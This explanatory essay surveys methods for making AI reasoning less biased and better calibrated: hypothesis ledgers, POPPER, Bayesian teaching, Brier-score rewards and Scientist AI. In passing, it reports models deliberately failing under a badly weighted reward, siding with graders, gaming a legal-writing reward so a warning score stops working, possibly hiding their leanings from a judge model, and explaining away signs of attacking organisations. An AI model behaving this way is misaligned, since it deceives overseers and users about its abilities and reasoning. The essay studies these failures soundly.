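The argument that misled Anthropic's monitor was one-sided. The easiest way to get the other side is to ask the model for it.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) tries to reduce bias with a single follow-up question, the one in its title. In one demonstration, Hills asked ChatGPT-4o to pair each word in a list with "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara the words about family and John the words about business. After the follow-up question, it replied that it had relied on gender stereotypes. In another demonstration, it answered a multiple-choice question about an invented disease, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was one of the options. When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that the disease seemed to be fictional. It did the same with a disease that Hills had made up, so the first result didn't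 come from recalling that disease from its training text.

The third demonstration concerned the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily when they have many options. ChatGPT described the effect as established and mentioned failed replications only after the follow-up. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

Hills ran each demonstration more than ten times, with consistent results, and three other models from 2025 behaved similarly. But Hills did not measure error rates, and all three first answers had a known flaw, so we can't tell how the question affects a good answer. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of almost any answer, so a model that says it whether it is right or wrong gives the user no reason to change their confidence. Lee's experiment with "Are you sure?" counted results for both right and wrong answers, and the challenge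 led the model to correct wrong ones but also to abandon some right ones.

In Hills's defence, the question is meant to elicit reasons and does not require a new answer. The claim about failed replications is specific enough for a user to look up. Knowing about them is useful even if the model would have said "yes" regardless, but the benefit depends on someone checking the reasons.

Prompts that ask for something specific, such as the opposites prompt that Jhaveri et al. used, seem to have larger effects than general advice given in advance. He et al. found that telling models to think critically barely changed their average Martingale Score.

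### Written aims

Developers also call for fair reasoning in documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence, avoid motivated reasoning and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. In 2025, OpenAI used a section of its Model Spec called "Seek the truth together" to tell models to be objective, express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency.

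The line about convenient conclusions is well chosen because it targets the double standard people showed in the death penalty experiment. An instruction to put accuracy first worked for GPT-6 Astra, but Howe and Carroll's experiments show that training can override written instructions. Anthropic had published its aim months before its models explained away signs that they were attacking real organisations.

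A stated aim is therefore evidence of what a developer wants, but we have to look at the model's behaviour to see whether the developer succeeded. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because a model trained on text that describes it as truth-seeking will probably describe itself that way however it reasons. A better test would give the model equally flawed evidence for and against a conclusion it favours, and compare how many flaws it reports on each side.

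### A ledger of hypotheses

Another approach is to change the program around the model so that the model has to keep a record of its hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Each hypothesis gets an entry with a prediction, a probability and a written reason for that probability. To change the probability, the agent has to attach a piece of evidence and certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below. The agent can add to the record but can't delete or rewrite anything.

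They tested it on three questions about crystals. A fixed computer model estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the agent had to work out which crystal structures the model assigns the lowest energy for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 registered sixteen hypotheses and settled all of them.

In some entries, the agent changed its mind. It assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on electron arrangement, then lowered the probability to 0.14. A revised version of the explanation fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of a final rule. The agent also checked each final rule on compounds it had not examined when forming the rule.

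However, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 fell below 0.5, and every one ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to good hypotheses, or that it may not have tested its favourites severely. The threshold for "supported" makes it easier for a hypothesis to end there without severe testing, because hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already high enough to qualify.

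The agent also states each new probability itself, and no program checks it against Bayes' rule. If the agent misreads a result, it can approve its own misreading and enter it in the ledger. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that a separate auditor check the evidence, or a program where possible. The ledger makes this practical because it shows what the agent believed before each test. With enough entries, an auditor could also check whether hypotheses that start at 0.8 turn out to be true about 80% of the time.

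In three runs with an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of the agent's classified steps were tests and none were explicit belief updates. The planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs, so this comparison shows that the ledger gets an agent to record its beliefs, but not that the agent reasons better. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and never attached a result to any of them. This dependence fits the small effect of scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues reported. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the agents with people.

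### Remembering earlier results

During a long search, an agent may also fail to connect a new hypothesis with what it has already found. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. AutoDiscovery looks for surprises, defined as results that greatly change a language model's belief. But it asked for the model's prior belief in each hypothesis without mentioning earlier results. For example, if it found that people with savings get mortgages more often, it could then count as a second surprise the finding that lenders more often reject people without savings.

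Agarwal and colleagues instead showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its prior. In runs of 200 tests, this reduced the average number of surprises from about 85 to 53. They call the 37.5% that disappeared spurious, but that is a net figure, because more than half of the original surprises disappeared and other findings became surprising only after the model saw the earlier results. Human experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier discoveries already pointed to 13 of 44 surprising findings in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

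They then changed how the system chose its tests. It skipped a hypothesis if earlier results had already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. Among the rest, it preferred those least like anything it had tested, and it removed duplicates. In runs of 500 tests, this produced about 31% more surprises, measured against the updated beliefs.

The filter can keep an early mistake from being corrected. If the first result was wrong and strongly affects the model's belief in a related hypothesis, the system will skip the test that might have exposed the error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. A designer could reserve part of the budget for repeating early tests. A surprise is also just a change in a model's belief, so a higher count of surprises doesn't establish that the system discovered more truths.

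### Tests with a controlled error rate

An agent that runs many tests can also reach a false conclusion by stopping when one succeeds. Suppose a hypothesis is false and each test has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck. The chance that at least one of ten independent tests will support it is about 40%.

POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits this risk. One language model designs tests of a hypothesis's consequences and another runs them. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. POPPER converts it into a score:

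e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

If there is no effect, the score averages at most 1. POPPER multiplies the scores together after each test and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10. Two tests with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01 score 2.5 and 5, and their product of 12.5 is enough. The chance that a false hypothesis ever reaches the threshold is at most 10%, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. POPPER did about as well as human scientists on biological hypotheses, in roughly a tenth of the time.

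The guarantee covers errors due to chance but not errors in reasoning, because it assumes that the p-values are valid and the tests bear on the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a gene controls an immune signal, and the agent finds that the gene is unusually active in immune cells. The p-value may be tiny, but many genes are active in these cells without controlling that signal. POPPER has a language model check each test's relevance, but an irrelevant test could still pass if that model makes the same mistake as the agent.

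POPPER mainly tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, rather than the hypothesis itself. It multiplies together the evidence scores from its tests. A failed test can at most halve the product, while a test with a p-value of 0.0001 multiplies it by 50. If the product doesn't reach the threshold, the hypothesis lacks support but may still be true. POPPER protects an agent from accepting a favoured theory because of a lucky result, but the agent still has to think of rival theories that would explain the same results.

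### Checkers outside the reasoner

A reasoner's bias matters much less where a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check the whole argument. A model that is biased toward its conjecture will then normally waste time at worst, for example by searching for a proof when it should be looking for a counterexample.

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A model could also state an easier theorem than the one it was asked to prove.

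Experiments are outside checks too. King points out that nature, unlike a competitor in business or war, isn't trying to deceive anyone. But a scientist or an agent has to interpret each measurement, and that interpretation can be biased. For most scientific questions, fairness has to come partly from the model, which is a reason to change its training.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

One way to train a model is to show it examples of good reasoning. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user chose, and tries again with new flights. Over five rounds, it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

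After five rounds, this program picked the user's choice 81% of the time. People, who saw a subset of the users, did so 47% of the time, and random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most of the language models, which were from 2024 and early 2025, improved little after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. They trained one version to give the right answer in every round and the other to copy the Bayesian program's guesses, which were often wrong early on. This table shows accuracy after the last round. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

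| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Online shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
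| Online shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Online shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training a model to copy a Bayesian program's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, worked better than training it on the right answers. In the first round, nobody can know which flight the user will choose, so a model trained on the right answer learns to give answers that the evidence can't support. The program's guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence so far.

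Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined whether the trained models had learned to use beliefs or just to produce similar answers. They overwrote part of Gemma's activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for it and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model got this right 77% of the time, while the model trained on right answers did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

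They also used probes to read each model's beliefs and put those beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the ideal program only from 84% to 86%. For the model trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had information about the user that it wasn't using.

The main objection is that the ideal program needs a complete list of hypotheses, which scientists don't have. Transfer to online shopping partly answers this objection, because Qiu and colleagues could not easily write an exact Bayesian program for that task. But all three tasks are about inferring preferences, and the ideal program started by treating all 624 possibilities as equally likely. The results show that developers can train small models to revise beliefs in better proportion to evidence, but not that such a model would give up a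 theory it had been defending.

The choice of teacher also matters. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained some models to imitate a larger language model on two guessing games. These students predicted their teacher's moves better than students with other teachers did, but only because their teacher was so predictable. The teacher itself succeeded in 0.2% of the games about circuits and 8% of those about films.

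### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating how sure it is. Ordinary training doesn't, because a grader that checks only the answer gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for knowledge and doesn't penalize a confident mistake.

Late-2026 models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis took the factual questions that each model failed to answer correctly and measured how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A capable model therefore doesn't have to guess often, though these figures don't show which differences in training matter.

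Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model believes, accurately, that its answer has a 0.70 chance of being right. Its expected squared error depends on what it states:

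- If it states 0.70, the error is 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21.
- If it states 0.95, the error is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27.

In general, the expected error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability and q is the probability the model outputs. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the expected error is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

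Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. It was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the new reward still did better, but its calibration error was 0.21, which means much of the benefit didn't carry over.

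The loss of accuracy can be larger. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on an 8-billion-parameter model, which got 52.1% of mathematics questions right, compared with 59.5% after training with the ordinary reward. Their own version also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and had a lower calibration error.

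A badly designed reward can even teach a model to fail on purpose. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence has no squared error, so its reward is zero. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p², which is better. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that this changes if the developer gives the penalty too much weight. With weight k, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

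p − k × p(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 4, a model that is 70% sure expects −0.14 for trying and zero for failing deliberately. Tan and colleagues report that models do learn to do this on some realistic datasets. Keeping the weight at 1 or below removes the incentive.

Other rewards can undo the benefit. Suppose raters' preference for confident answers adds 0.2 × q to the reward. A model that believes 0.70 would then do best by stating 0.80. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that when the bonus for confidence isn't linear, a proper scoring rule can limit overconfidence but not remove it, and that better training data won't help.

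Calibration is also different from fairness. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.60 for every answer has no calibration error, even if it ignores evidence about particular questions. The Brier score rewards a model for telling easy questions from hard ones, but it scores only the final probability, which can be accurate even after a biased search. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a reward that partly addresses this problem by scoring a model's belief against the evidence it has seen so far, so a lucky guess earns nothing extra.

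### Training on the bias score itself

If researchers can measure bias, a developer could reward a model for reducing it. He et al. suggest turning their Martingale Score into a training objective. They argue that if both the Martingale Score and the Brier score fell, this would be further evidence that the Martingale Score measures something real.

The second condition is essential because a model can get a perfect Martingale Score by never updating its beliefs. Training might also teach a model to hide its leanings from the judge model that reads its text. This possibility should be taken seriously because the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed.

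*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how training can make a warning score uninformative. Researchers trained a model on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of legal writing, and designed a separate warning score to detect overuse of such features. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 and varied among both right and wrong answers. After training, nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and nearly every answer was wrong. The warning score was never part of the reward, but the two depended on some of the same features. The researchers conclude that a warning measure must be structurally independent of the reward.

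Some rewards at least block the obvious shortcuts. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) puts a misleading or correct hint in each question. The model gets a bonus for resisting a wrong hint and loses points for following one. It gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct hint, so it can't gain by always following hints. A separate reward for accuracy discourages it from always rejecting them. But a model could learn to recognise this style of hint and still be swayed by other styles.

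A developer who trains a model on one measure of bias should therefore reserve other measures for testing. For example, after training a model to lower its Martingale Score, the developer could test it on reversed data like Zhang and Li's. If the model still ignored the data, the training would have improved its score more than its reasoning.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a fundamentally different kind of system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system would treat each sentence people write as evidence of what someone said, which may or may not be true, rather than learn to imitate it.

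The system would not have to choose a favourite theory. Its prediction would be an average over all of them:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose it has three theories about a new drug:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 90% |

A reasoner that uses only theory A will report a 1% chance of harm. The weighted average across all the theories is 0.006 + 0.15 + 0.09, or about 25%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose probability of harm is too high.

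Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the idea. The closest working systems include King and colleagues' robot scientist Adam and Qiu and colleagues' flight program. Bengio's group had earlier developed networks that learn to propose candidates, such as molecules or causal diagrams, in proportion to a score. None of these systems can weigh theories about the world in general.

One objection to averaging over all possible theories is that it takes too much computation. If a theory consists of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, there are about a billion possible theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability, and argue that more computation will bring its answers closer to the exact average. But a sample can miss an unlikely theory that matters. If a theory that predicts disaster has a probability of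 one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 theories will miss it about 90% of the time.

Another objection is that the right theory may not be among those the system can generate, which is known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. The system could keep generating new theories, especially when all the existing ones predict badly. A designer could also reserve some probability for "none of these", but that option makes no predictions, so it can indicate that the right theory is missing but not what that theory is.

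It is also uncertain whether a system trained this way would have no goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that each question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, so a perfectly trained system could not slant its answers. But real training is imperfect, and an error that happened to serve some goal could be hard to detect. A user could also create an agent by repeatedly asking the system which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying it out.

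Even without goals, the system could have confirmation bias. If its generator mostly proposed variations on theories that had already done well, the system would keep finding support for one family of theories and rarely consider others. To detect this, its developers could give it data from an artificial world where a different family of theories is true and check how soon it proposes one of them.
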